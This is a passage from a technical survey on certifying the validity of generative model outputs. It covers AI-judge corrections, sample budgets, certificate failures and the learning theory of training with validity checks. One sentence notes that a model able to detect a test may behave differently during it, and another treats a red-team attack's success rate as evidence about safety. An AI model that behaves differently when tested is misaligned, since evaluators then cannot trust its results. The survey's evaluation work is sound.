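3. On the n checked outputs, subtract the human average from the proxy average. The difference estimates the proxy's bias.
4. Subtract that bias from the average in step 1.

The variance of the result is

Var(proxy) / N + Var(proxy − human) / n

and the 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Proxy scores are cheap, so the tester can make N large and the first term small. The second term depends on how much the proxy's errors vary, so a large but constant bias does no harm. The method does require that nobody trained or adjusted the proxy on the outputs in the test.

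Suppose people check 400 outputs and find 80 invalid, or 20 percent. An AI judge flags 64 of those 80 and 24 of the 320 valid ones, for a total of 22 percent, which is two points too high. The judge then flags 22.5 percent of 10,000 other outputs. Subtracting the two-point excess gives a corrected estimate of 20.5 percent, with a margin of error of ±3.2 points, compared with ±3.9 points from the 400 human checks alone.

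The tester can do better by giving the judge less weight. *PPI++* (2023) introduced an automatic way to choose a weight between the human-only estimate and the corrected one, so that a poor proxy does little harm. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and human verdicts, the best weight brings the variance down to

(Var(human) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

In the example, ρ is 0.7 and the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.65. The margin falls to ±2.9 points. Reaching that margin without the judge would take about 756 human checks, so using the judge saves about 59 hours at ten minutes a check. With unlimited proxy scores, each human check would be equivalent to 1/(1 − 0.49), or about two, checks made without the judge.

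The gain from using a judge shrinks when invalid outputs are rare. If 1 percent of a generator's outputs are invalid, and a judge catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of valid ones, the judge agrees with people on 95 percent of outputs. But of every 10,000 outputs, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so its correlation with the human verdicts is only 0.36. Each human check combined with the judge then provides as much information as about 1.15 human checks alone.

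Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn judge verdicts into a pass-or-fail test. They translate the limit on invalidity into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags:

flag limit = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × ε2

For this judge and a 1 percent limit, the flag limit is 5.85 percent. The tester has to estimate the judge's two rates from human checks, so the method lowers the flag limit further to allow for errors in those estimates. But the judge would flag 5 percent of even a perfect generator's outputs, which leaves less than one percentage point for that allowance. By the method's formula, a tester would need to check over 1,700 valid outputs to give a perfect generator even a 50 percent chance of passing, while the zero-failure test would pass it after 299. The method works better with looser limits. The paper's illustration uses a limit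 of 25 percent, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and the paper proves that the method beats human checks alone only when the judge is good enough. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses the same problem by using known bounds on the judge's error rates.

### Why a judge rarely does better than halving the work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. It applies when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the generator's outputs are valid:

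0.5 ≤ judge's agreement rate ≤ generator's validity rate

Under this condition, proxy scores can at most halve the number of human checks needed, no matter how many scores the tester collects. The condition is likely to hold for a new model that is better than any available judge, if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The proof first shows that the tuned estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate that uses the same random samples and yes-or-no verdicts, so no method can make a human check worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) checks. It then shows that ρ² is at most one half under the condition.

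The reason is easiest to see for a judge that gives calibrated probabilities, so that 90 percent of the outputs it rates at 0.9 are valid. When such a judge gives an output probability s of being valid, its expected squared error is s(1 − s). If it then returns a random verdict, "valid" with probability s and "invalid" otherwise, that verdict is wrong with probability 2s(1 − s). The judge's mean squared error is therefore half its disagreement rate. Let b be the share of outputs that are valid, so the generator fails at rate 1 − b. If the judge disagrees with the truth at least that often, its mean squared error is at least (1 − b)/2. The true verdicts have variance b(1 − b), and dividing the error by this variance shows that the judge leaves at least 1/(2b) of it unexplained. This is at least half, because b cannot exceed 1.

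For a generator that is right 90 percent of the time, a judge that is also right 90 percent of the time leaves at least 56 percent of the variance unexplained, so each human check is worth at most 1.8 checks made without the judge. Judges have to improve as generators do. A judge with 98 percent accuracy would be well beyond the limit for this generator but still subject to it for one that is right 99 percent of the time.

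In experiments, Dorner and colleagues used leading models to judge other models' answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The factor stayed below two except when the judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judges report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped slightly.

If a judge makes only a fraction ε of the generator's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many errors could in principle reduce the number of human checks needed by a factor of 20. Such a judge could exist where checking is much easier than generating, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. A tester may also gain something by choosing outputs for human checking more carefully, since the theorem assumes they are picked uniformly at random.

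### Choosing which outputs a person sees

A tester with a fixed budget has to decide how many outputs to send to people and which ones. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best rules for both. If the tester sends every output to a person with the same probability, the best probability is

√( (price of a proxy score / price of a check) × D / (V − D) )

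where D is the proxy's mean squared error and V is the variance of the human verdicts. If D is close to V or larger, the proxy isn't worth using and the tester should check everything. In the example with 20 percent invalidity, the judge disagrees with people on 10 percent of outputs, so D is 0.10 and V is 0.16. If a check costs 100 times as much as a proxy score, people should see about 13 percent of the outputs. The estimate then costs about 27 percent less than it would with human checks alone.

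Under the active rule, the tester sends an output to a person with a probability proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error on that output, and always sends it if the expected error is above a threshold. An output with a 36 percent chance of a wrong proxy verdict is three times as likely to be checked by a person as one with a 4 percent chance. To keep the estimate unbiased, the tester divides each correction by the output's probability of being selected, so a correction to an output with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

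Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on comparisons of answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. To estimate GPT-4's win rate to within a typical error of five points, the active rule needed about 40 percent of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. That rater was an AI model, which a smaller model imitated, and people may be harder to predict. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, both rules saved money, but the active rule did little better than the fixed probability. With yes-or-no verdicts, a good proxy makes few errors, so uncertainty about its verdicts varies too little between answers for an active rule to help much.

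The inverse weights can also make the estimate worse. If the proxy is confidently wrong about an output, that output is unlikely to be selected but gets a huge weight if it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighted methods of this kind did no better than uniform sampling on free-text tasks. They instead asked a smaller model each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning. They then took more labels from groups where they expected results to vary more. Their method needed 22.9 percent fewer labels on average for the same precision.

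Earlier models' results can help even more. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use them to estimate which questions are hard and which ones models tend to get right or wrong together. They then test a new model on the questions that should reveal most about its overall score. In their experiments, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with as few as one-fifth of the questions. But the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning it holds approximately when the number of questions is large. A simple bound that holds for any number of questions gave an interval of ±157 percentage points after 1,200 labels, which is useless for a score between 0 and 100.

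An older and simpler method gives much of the benefit. The tester sorts outputs into bands by proxy score, checks a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, and averages the results. Suppose 80 percent of outputs have good proxy scores and 5 percent of those are invalid, while 80 percent of the rest are invalid. Overall invalidity is then 20 percent, and a simple random sample has a variance of 0.16 per check. Sampling each band separately prevents chance from overrepresenting one band and cuts the variance to 0.07, so each check gives as much precision as about 2.3 checks in a simple random sample. The tuned correction would give the same gain with unlimited proxy scores, because both methods use the same difference between the bands.

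*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the more elaborate methods add to simple banding with ten bands, using human preference data and answers from 19 question-answering systems. Even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent. One active method beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems but beat simple banding for only four.

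Moving checks towards the bands where the proxy's scores implied the most uncertainty halved the error for one system but raised it by 72 percent for another. In the second system, the scores implied that almost all outputs in the top band were valid, so the number of checks there fell from 25 to five, but 23 percent of those outputs were invalid. Using a first round of checks to decide how many each band should get worked better, lowering the error for 17 of the 19 systems. But when the testers also counted that first round in the final estimate, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 88 to 94 percent.

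For most testers, then, proportional banding is the sensible place to start. It is also safe to combine with the zero-failure test, because if the sample matches the bands' proportions exactly, a bad generator is no more likely to pass all 299 checks than it would be with purely random sampling.

### How a certificate fails

A certificate covers a generator's outputs on the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a model fails on 0.2 percent of easy prompts and 5 percent of hard ones. If a tenth of the prompts are hard, its overall failure rate is 0.68 percent and it meets a 1 percent limit. If users later bring harder problems and the share of hard prompts rises to 40 percent, the failure rate rises to 2.1 percent, although the model has not changed. Similarly, the SysML certificate covers only the mixture of four language models in the test. If each had handled a quarter of the 604 cases, the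 results would show only that any one model's failure rate was below about 2 percent.

Testers often start with the wrong mix because they use whatever test cases they already have. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that such cases often do not follow the distribution the system will meet in use. The outputs must also be independent. A tester who draws ten outputs for each of 30 prompts has 300 outputs, but if the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, they amount to only 30 checks, and the bound is about 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Kaur adds that a model able to detect a test may behave differently during it, and a larger sample of the same kind would not reveal this.

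The tester can also bias the sample by choosing which outputs to check. Someone who redraws whenever an output looks odd, or who submits only the best of several attempts, has tested the generator together with their own filter. Users who receive the first attempt may see many more failures. Deliberately picking suspicious outputs finds failures quickly, but it tends to overstate the failure rate in normal use unless the tester knows each output's chance of selection and corrects for it.

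Hand-picked tests can still provide valuable evidence of another kind. In an example from Kaur, a skilled attack gets a harmful output from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the unsafe model's harm rate on ordinary prompts is 0.1 percent and the safe model's is 0.05 percent, one failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful output. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence of safety or harm, however high its success rate.

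A certificate does not cover a retrained generator, because the checked outputs came from the old one. If the developer trained the new generator on the failures that the checks found, it will probably avoid those particular mistakes, so rerunning the same cases mostly tests whether it has memorized them. The old result applies to the new generator only to the extent that the two are similar. If the probability of every set of outputs differs by at most half a percentage point between them, the rate of invalid outputs can have risen by at most half a percentage point. Developers can seldom establish such a bound for a large model.

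Fresh outputs fix the memory problem, but repeated attempts can still produce a pass by luck. A developer who retrains and takes a new 299-check test after every failure has about an even chance of passing within 14 rounds, even if every version is slightly over the limit. Halving the permitted risk of a false pass each round, starting at 2.5 percent, keeps the total from exceeding 5 percent. The first test then takes 368 checks, and each later test takes about 69 more than the previous one.

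## Training a generator to avoid invalid outputs: the worst case

If a generator fails its certification test, the developer has to train a better one, and can use validity checks during training as well as to test the result. In 2018, Hanneke and colleagues worked out how many checks this training requires in the worst case. They assume that at least one model in the class Q produces only valid outputs, but they assume nothing about the validity function, so the valid items need not follow any pattern.

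Suppose the items are the 100 cells of a 10-by-10 grid, and each model in Q picks a cell at random from some rectangle. The 36 valid cells form an L, with one strip two cells wide up the left side and another along the bottom. The examples are spread evenly over the L. Only the whole grid covers every example, and 64 percent of its outputs are invalid. The best fully valid rectangle is either strip, which covers 20 of the 36 valid cells. With the capped log-loss and M = 10, the whole grid has a loss of 4.6 and the strip has a loss of 6.1, so a developer who only fits the examples gets the mostly invalid model.

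Hanneke and colleagues describe a similar problem with a text corpus that mixes poems by four-year-olds with papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*. If no model in Q can write correct proofs, a fully valid model may have to generate only poems. The cap M limits how much this increases the loss. If a tenth of the corpus is mathematics and M = 10, omitting the papers adds 1 to the loss.

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) proves that examples alone may not identify the valid model, even when there are only two to choose from. In its construction, one model draws numbers evenly from the left half of the interval from 0 to 1, and the other draws from the right half. In one possible world, every number in the left half is valid, but only a huge, finite set of scattered numbers in the right half is. The examples are split equally between the left half and this set. In the other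 possible world, the two halves swap roles. If the set is large enough, the examples look evenly spread over the whole interval in both worlds, so the learner can only guess which model is valid. Practically every output of the wrong model is invalid, so checking one output from either model would show which is the valid one.

### A needle among a million models

With more models, a proper learner, which must return a member of Q, may need a huge number of checks. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a class in which model number i outputs 0 half the time and i the other half. The true data consist only of zeros, and the only valid outputs are 0 and one secret number. All the models give 0 the same probability, so they have the same loss and the examples don't help the learner choose between them. Every model except the one that outputs the secret number has an invalidity of one half.

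The learner has to look for the secret number by checking one number at a time, and each "no" rules out only one model. With a million models, a three-in-four chance of success takes about 750,000 checks, or 125,000 hours at ten minutes a check. A validity oracle doesn't answer questions like "Is the secret number below 500,000?" If it did, and each question split the remaining candidates in half, 20 answers would be enough to identify the right model, because 2^20 is just over a million.

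An improper learner can return a generator that always outputs 0. This generator never produces an invalid output and needs no checks. Its log-loss is 0, compared with about 0.69 for every model in Q.

Letting the learner go outside the class helps much less in ordinary classification, where it has to predict labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) finds no essential advantage in returning a rule from outside the class when the class has finite VC dimension and contains the true rule. If an outside rule labels a representative set of items correctly, some rule in the class gives the same labels, so the learner can return that one instead. The learner has no such substitute in the needle example, because no member of Q behaves like the generator that always outputs 0.

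### Why simple boxes can be just as hard

The needle class is artificial, but Hanneke and colleagues prove a similar result for boxes, which extend rectangles to any number of dimensions. They first give a proper algorithm. The best valid box can be shrunk until every side touches an example, without losing any of the examples inside. The smaller box is still valid and gives each of those examples at least as much probability, so its loss is no higher. The learner therefore needs to consider only boxes whose sides all touch examples. A rectangle has four sides, so 200 examples define at most 200^4, or 1.6 billion, such rectangles, and the learner tests each one by checking random outputs drawn from it. In d dimensions the exponent is 2d, so the number of checks can grow exponentially with d.

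The lower bound shows that no proper learner can avoid exponential growth. To illustrate the construction, suppose there are 3,000 ingredients and an item is any combination of them. Each example is a single ingredient, and all 3,000 are equally common. Combinations of fewer than 500 ingredients are always valid. A larger combination is valid only if all its ingredients are on a secret list of 1,000. Each relevant model has its own list and includes each ingredient on it with probability one half. The loss is the share of examples that a model can never produce. The model with the secret list produces only valid combinations but misses 2,000 of the 3,000 examples, so its loss is 2/3.

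The learner must come within 1/6,000 of that loss and keep invalidity at or below one quarter. Missing one more ingredient would add 1/3,000 to the loss, so the learner's list needs at least 1,000 ingredients. If any of them is not on the secret list, half of the outputs contain it. More than half of those outputs have at least 500 ingredients and are therefore invalid, so more than a quarter of all outputs are invalid. The learner therefore has to find the secret list exactly.

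The learner can't infer anything about the secret list from the examples, because every ingredient is equally common whatever the list contains. Checks on combinations of fewer than 500 ingredients always come back valid, and checks on combinations of more than 1,000 always come back invalid, so the learner can learn only from checking combinations in between. Suppose the secret list comes from a pool of candidate lists, any two of which share fewer than 500 ingredients. A combination of 500 or more can then fit inside at most one candidate. If the check comes back invalid, the learner can rule out at most that candidate. It comes back valid only if that candidate is the secret list.

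Hanneke and colleagues use random lists to prove that a large enough pool exists. With d = 3,000 ingredients to choose from, two random lists of 1,000 share about 333 on average, and the chance that they share 500 or more is at most e^(−d/108), or less than one in a trillion. A pool of e^(d/216) lists, about 1.08 million, contains about 580 billion pairs. On average, fewer than one of these pairs shares 500 or more ingredients, so at least one pool of this size has no such pairs. With this pool, the learner needs about 540,000 checks for an even chance of finding the list. With 6,000 ingredients, the pool has more than a trillion lists. In general, the number of checks is at least 2^Ω(d), where Ω(d) means some constant multiple of d.

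The loss tolerance ε1 in this proof is 1/(2d), so Rittler and Chaudhuri restate the bound as 2^Ω(1/ε1), which is weak unless the tolerance is very small. With the proof's own constants, the bound reaches half a million checks only at a tolerance of about 1/6,000, and at a more ordinary 0.01 it guarantees almost nothing. The models in the needle class, by contrast, have equal losses, so the search is necessary at any loss tolerance, provided the permitted invalidity is below one half.

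Rittler and Chaudhuri trace the difficulty to a mismatch between the models and the data. Each example here has one ingredient, but a model with 1,000 ingredients on its list produces combinations of about 500, so valid examples give no information about whether those combinations are valid. An improper learner can again avoid the problem, this time by returning a generator that outputs one random ingredient. That generator's outputs are always valid, and it covers every example.

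### The improper algorithm

In both constructions a person can see the improper answer at once. Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm finds a good answer for any finite class that contains a fully valid model. It uses P examples and up to R rounds, with T checks in each round:

1. Draw P examples and start an empty exclusion list.
2. Consider the models in Q that give zero probability to everything on the exclusion list. Choose the one with the lowest average loss on the examples.
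3. Draw T outputs from that model and check each one.
4. If all T are valid, return the model and stop.
5. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the exclusion list and go back to step 2, for up to R rounds in total.
6. If no model has passed after R rounds, pick one of the rounds at random. Return a generator that draws an output from that round's model and keeps it only if the model from at least one later round could also produce it. Otherwise, the generator returns a known valid item, such as a training example.

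Suppose a learner runs ten rounds of this on the needle class. The first round might choose model 17. About half of its outputs are 17, which the oracle rejects, so the learner adds 17 to its exclusion list. The second round might choose model 4,052, which fails the same way. After ten rounds the learner has almost certainly not found the secret number, so it goes to step 6 and picks, say, the first round. When model 17 outputs 0, the generator keeps it, because the later models can also produce 0. If the output is 17, which no later model can produce, the generator returns a training example instead, which is 0. The final generator therefore always outputs 0, as the improper answer above does. If the learner remembers earlier answers, it needs only ten checks, whereas a proper learner would need hundreds of thousands.

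Exclusion is useful because a model usually can't exclude one item without excluding others. For example, the character models of LaTeX formulas can give a broken formula zero probability only by forbidding at least one of the character choices that lead to it. This also removes every other formula that relies on that choice, which may include some valid ones. If Q instead contained a separate model for every possible set of formulas, the learner could drop each failed formula and change nothing else, so it would learn nothing from the failures about unchecked formulas. This is why the number of checks in the theorem depends on the size of Q.

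### Why both guarantees hold

The final generator rarely produces invalid outputs because each round's checks restrict which models step 2 can choose later. For any model q in Q, the invalid overlap between a round's model and q is the chance that the round's model produces an invalid output that q could also produce. If this overlap is at least ε2/R, the T checked outputs will almost certainly include such an output. That output goes on the exclusion list, so step 2 can't choose q in any later round.

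Every model that step 2 chooses later therefore has an invalid overlap below ε2/R. The final generator releases an invalid output only if one of these later models supports it. There are fewer than R of them, so the total invalidity is below ε2. With ten rounds and ε2 = 1 percent, each later model contributes less than 0.1 percentage points.

The same argument determines how large T must be. In every round, the T outputs have to reveal any large overlap with any model in Q, which takes about (R/ε2) × log|Q| outputs, where |Q| is the number of models. A tester running a zero-failure test can stop at the first invalid output, but the learner has to finish the round because the remaining outputs may expose overlaps with other models.

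The best fully valid model is always available in step 2, because the exclusion list contains only invalid items and this model gives them all zero probability. The learner therefore never chooses a model that fits the examples worse than this one. With enough examples, every model's average loss on them is close to its true loss, so the true loss of any chosen model is at most slightly higher than that of the best fully valid model.

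But the filter in step 6 can also remove valid items. Suppose only the models from rounds 2, 3 and 7 can produce a certain example. If the learner picks round 2 or 3, the filter keeps the example because the model from round 7 supports it. If the learner picks round 7, the filter removes it. In general, an example can be lost this way only if the learner picks the last round whose model supports it, which a random pick does with probability at most 1/R. Losing an example adds at most M to the loss, so the average extra loss is at most M/R. Running about M/ε1 rounds keeps this close to ε1. A fixed choice of round could be much worse. For instance, if the learner always picked the last round, the filter would reject everything, because no later model exists to support it.

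Hanneke and colleagues set the constants so that both guarantees hold together with probability at least 3/4, which repeated runs can raise.

### How many checks the algorithm needs

Theorem 3 in the paper gives the totals, up to constant factors:

examples: (M/ε1)² × log|Q|

checks: (M/ε1)² × log|Q| / ε2

Suppose M/ε1 = 10, ε2 = 0.01 and Q contains a million models. If we drop the constants and use natural logarithms, the learner needs about 1,400 examples and ten rounds of 13,800 checks, or 138,000 in total. The table shows how the totals change with each requirement.

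| Setting | Examples | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,400 | 138,000 |
| ε2 cut from 1% to 0.1% | 1,400 | 1,380,000 |
| ε1 halved | 5,500 | 553,000 |
| A trillion models instead of a million | 2,800 | 276,000 |

Checks outnumber examples by a factor of about 1/ε2, or 100 in the starting case. A stricter limit on invalidity widens the gap, because the learner uses examples only to measure the loss. Multiplying the number of models in the class by a million only doubles both totals, whereas in the needle class it would multiply a proper learner's checks by a million.

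At ten minutes a check, 138,000 checks take 23,000 hours, or more than eleven years of full-time work for one person. Certifying a finished generator at the same 1 percent limit takes 299 checks if none fail, so training requires about 460 times as many checks as certification. With an automatic oracle that takes a hundredth of a second per check, such as a fast compiler, the 138,000 checks take 23 minutes.

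These totals are a better guide to how the number of checks grows than to how many a real run would need. The published proof uses 32M/ε1 rounds and allows only a tiny chance of missing an overlap. With those constants, the example needs about 220 million checks. But a real run may stop early if a model passes in one of the first rounds. Hanneke and colleagues also don't prove that an improper learner needs this many checks, so a better algorithm might use far fewer. Rittler and Chaudhuri point out that such lower bounds are hard to prove because they must hold for learners that can both collect examples and choose what to check.

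The algorithm also works for infinite classes. Hanneke and colleagues replace log|Q| in the number of checks with the VC dimension of the models' supports (the sets of items they can produce), times log(1/ε2). For boxes in d dimensions, the VC dimension is 2d, so at fixed tolerances the number of checks grows only in proportion to d. The number of examples depends on a similar measure of how much the models' losses can vary.

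### When even the best model makes some mistakes

All of this requires Q to contain a model that never produces an invalid output. Hanneke and colleagues also study partial validity, which compares the learner with the lowest-loss model whose invalidity is at most α. The learner's loss must be within ε1 of that model's loss, and its invalidity must be at most α + ε2. If α is 2 percent and ε2 is 1 percent, up to 3 percent of the learner's outputs may be invalid.

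An exclusion list no longer works, because the benchmark may itself produce some of the items on it. The learner has to estimate how often each model fails. Checking a million models separately would take far too many checks, so the algorithm shares them:

1. Set a loss level, starting at zero, and collect every model whose average loss on the examples is no higher.
2. Draw outputs from an equal mixture of these models and check them.
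3. If the mixture's estimated invalidity is low enough, return the mixture.
4. Otherwise, use the same checks to estimate each model's invalidity. An output that a model produces five times as often as the mixture does counts five times in that model's estimate.
5. Remove the models that fail too often and go back to step 2. If no models remain, raise the loss level by ε1/3 and start again.

A few outputs with huge weights could make these estimates unreliable, so the algorithm limits the weights to 3M/ε1, or 30 in the running example. If a model gives an item more than 30 times the mixture's probability, the algorithm treats that model as producing a known valid item instead. The mixture's probability is the average over all the models, so at most one model in 30 can exceed the limit for any given item. The replacements therefore add at most ε1/3 to the loss.

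The proof also requires a convex loss, which ensures that a mixture's loss is no higher than the average loss of its members. The capped log-loss is not convex, but Hanneke and colleagues give a smoothed version, log(1/(q(x) + e^(−M))), which is convex.

Theorem 4 puts the number of checks at the order of

(M/(ε1 × ε2))³ × log²|Q| × log(M log|Q|/(ε1 × ε2))

In the same example, this comes to about 190 billion checks without the last factor and 1.8 trillion with it. Even the smaller figure is more than a million times the 138,000 needed under full validity. At a hundredth of a second each, 190 billion checks would take one machine about 60 years. The number of examples is still around 1,400.

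Most of the increase comes from having to estimate a failure rate. When the benchmark is perfect, a single failure rules out a model. Otherwise, the algorithm has to measure the failure rate to within ε2, which takes on the order of 1/ε2² checks. Each batch may also eliminate only about ε2/5 of the remaining models, so the algorithm may need many batches. The number of checks therefore grows with 1/ε2³, so halving ε2 multiplies it by about eight.

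The partial-validity algorithm also takes too much computation for large classes, because it lists all the models and evaluates each one on every checked output. That is feasible for a million small models but not for all possible settings of a neural network. The earlier algorithm needs no such list because it uses an optimisation routine to search for a model. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm for partial validity exists when the learner has such a routine.

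In the partial-validity version, the oracle can grade an item between 0 and 1, so it could handle a marking scale like First Proof's. The known valid item can also be a dummy symbol that stands for giving no answer.

### Why language models don't fit the theorem

Language models usually fall under partial validity. At each step, a typical language model gives every word in its vocabulary nonzero probability, so it can in principle produce any text. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes such a model as a blend of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. The small probability on every word helps in training, because log-loss is infinite when a word occurs that the model gave zero probability.

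These small probabilities add up over a long text. If each word has a one in 100,000 chance of making the text invalid, about 0.5 percent of 500-word texts and about 4.9 percent of 5,000-word texts are invalid. When every model in the class can produce every text, none of them is fully valid and the benchmark in Theorem 3 doesn't exist. The algorithm also stops working, because no model satisfies the condition in step 2 after the first invalid output. The filter in step 6 wouldn't help either, because every model can produce every output.

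A developer can restore the zeros by truncating the model, which means setting every word probability below some threshold to zero and rescaling the rest. Some truncated models may be fully valid, in which case Theorem 3 applies again. But truncation removes only unlikely words, and an invalid text can consist entirely of likely ones. For instance, a wrong proof may use only standard phrases in a normal order. A threshold strict enough to rule out all such proofs might leave the model unable to write many correct ones.

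The size of the class is also a problem. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With the same tolerances as before, Theorem 3 would require 1.1 trillion examples and 110 trillion checks. These numbers may be far higher than necessary, because the theorem covers every possible setting, including many that training would never reach. Still, the theorem gives no usable budget for a model of this size.

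### The search for a model that avoids known failures

Theorem 3 treats the search in step 2 as a single operation, however long it takes. Rittler and Chaudhuri call the routine assumed to perform this search a constrained ERM oracle. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the data. The constraint is that the model must give every excluded item zero probability.

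This search can be very hard even for boxes. If the loss counts the examples that a box misses, step 2 has to find the box that contains the most examples and no excluded points. This problem is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow, so no known method solves every case quickly. For two dimensions, *Maximum-Weight Planar Boxes in O(n2) Time (and Better)* (Barbay, Chan and colleagues, 2013) gives a method that takes points with positive or negative weights and finds the box with the highest total weight, in time at most proportional to the square of the number of points. A learner could use this method by giving each example a weight of 1 and each excluded point a large negative weight.

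A fast search routine would not always be enough for efficient learning. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies a related problem in which the learner sees random valid items and must learn to produce all valid items about equally often, without being able to check whether other items are valid. The paper constructs a class in which a computer can quickly find a rule that fits any labelled data, and can quickly sample the items that any known rule accepts. Even so, no efficient algorithm can learn to generate from the examples, provided that there are digital signatures that nobody can forge after seeing many random signed messages. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed would grow only with the VC dimension. The paper also gives conditions under which a fitting routine is enough, but the learner must then be able to sample from the items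 that several rules all accept.

Developers usually train neural networks in ways that discourage invalid outputs but don't strictly exclude them. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023) describes ways to train on valid and invalid designs together. The simplest is to label each design as valid or invalid and ask the trained model for valid ones, though specialised training methods worked better. *GLUE* (2025), also on engineering design, calls labelled invalid data a partial remedy for models that violate constraints.

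A small experiment in *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) shows why training on invalid items helps. The model learned to sample points on a square grid with high rewards near the corners, but one quadrant was invalid. When it trained only on valid points, it still assigned noticeable probability to the invalid quadrant because it extended the symmetry of the other three. Penalizing invalid points removed most of that probability.

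But the proof of Theorem 3 doesn't cover such penalties, because it relies on each excluded item permanently ruling out every model that could produce it, and a penalised model can still give that item a small probability. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, come closer to strict exclusion with an image generator trained on both wanted and unwanted examples. They prove that it avoids regions where the unwanted examples dominate. That suits a task such as keeping a copyrighted character out of generated pictures, but it would be less suitable for generating proofs, where a valid proof and an invalid one may differ by a single symbol.

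## Assumptions that reduce the number of checks

The worst-case totals allow for a model class that fits the data badly and a validity rule with no pattern. Rittler and Chaudhuri studied cases where one of these difficulties is absent. If the model class contains the true distribution, examples alone can be enough. If validity follows a fairly simple rule, a learner can estimate that rule from checks and use the estimate as a filter.

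### When the class contains the true distribution

Suppose the true distribution p is a member of Q, and the learner picks the model with the lowest log-loss on the examples. This is the maximum-likelihood model, the one that gives the whole set of examples the highest probability. Since p never produces an invalid item, a model with invalidity above ε2 differs from p by more than ε2 in the probability of producing one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of items, so here it also exceeds ε2.

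Likelihood penalizes a model for giving probability to invalid items, even when nobody has labelled anything invalid, because that probability has to come from the valid items. A model that copies the true distribution p but puts 1 percent of its probability on nonsense gives each valid example 99 percent of its true probability, and a set of 1,000 such examples about 1/23,000 of its true probability.

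Another bad model might make up the shortfall by favouring valid items that happen to be the examples, but this is unlikely when there are many examples. Suppose the bad model's likelihood on a set of n examples is at least as high as p's. By definition, p is no more likely to produce such a set than the bad model is. Sets drawn from p contain only valid items, so the chance of drawing such a set from p is at most the bad model's chance of producing n valid items in a row, which is at most (1 − ε2)^n. The zero-failure test uses the same formula, with checks in place of examples. After 299 examples, a model with 1 percent invalidity has at most a 5 percent chance of fitting them as well as p does.

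If Q contains a million models, each of them gets a chance to be lucky. Keeping the total risk at δ takes (ln|Q| + ln(1/δ))/ε2 examples, or about 1,700 for 1 percent invalidity and a 5 percent risk. Bringing the total variation distance below ε1 takes about 2(ln|Q| + ln(1/δ))/ε1² examples, or 3,400 for ε1 = 0.1. Up to constants, the learner therefore needs

log|Q| / min(ε1², ε2)

examples and no checks. The worst-case algorithm needed 138,000 checks for the same million models and the same limit on invalidity.

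Limiting invalidity takes relatively few examples because the bound depends on ε2 rather than ε2². A learner could also guarantee at most 1 percent invalidity by getting the total variation distance below 1 percent, but that would take about 336,000 examples.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, cite a bound by Foster and colleagues that leads to nearly the same number. The bound is on the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² over every item x. On an invalid item p(x) is zero, so the term is q(x), and the invalidity of q can't exceed the sum. When p is in the class, the sum for the fitted model is at most 2 ln(|Q|/δ)/n, which falls to 1 percent after about 3,400 examples. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the texts, so long texts need no more examples than short ones if the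 class is the same size.

Rittler and Chaudhuri also prove that a proper learner without checks can't improve on the 1/ε2 scaling in the number of examples. With ε2 = 1 percent, for example, a learner might have to choose between two models, one drawing numbers evenly from 0 to 0.98 and the other from 0.02 to 1. One of them is the true distribution, and everything outside its range is invalid, so about 2 percent of the wrong model's outputs are invalid. The models give equal probability to every number between 0.02 and 0.98, so only an example near one end can tell them apart. With 12 examples, there is a 78 percent chance that none lands there and the learner has to guess, whereas one check on the number 0.99 would show which model is right. In general, with 1/(8ε2) examples or fewer, any proper learner without checks fails at least a quarter of the time in one of the two cases.

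### Keeping the log-loss finite

The best-fitting model may still have infinite log-loss, because it may give zero probability to a rare item that p can produce but that isn't among the examples. Rittler and Chaudhuri fix this by having the final generator pick an item uniformly at random with probability min(ε1, ε2)/8 and use the fitted model otherwise. With ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.01, about one output in 800 is picked at random, which adds at most 0.125 percentage points to invalidity.

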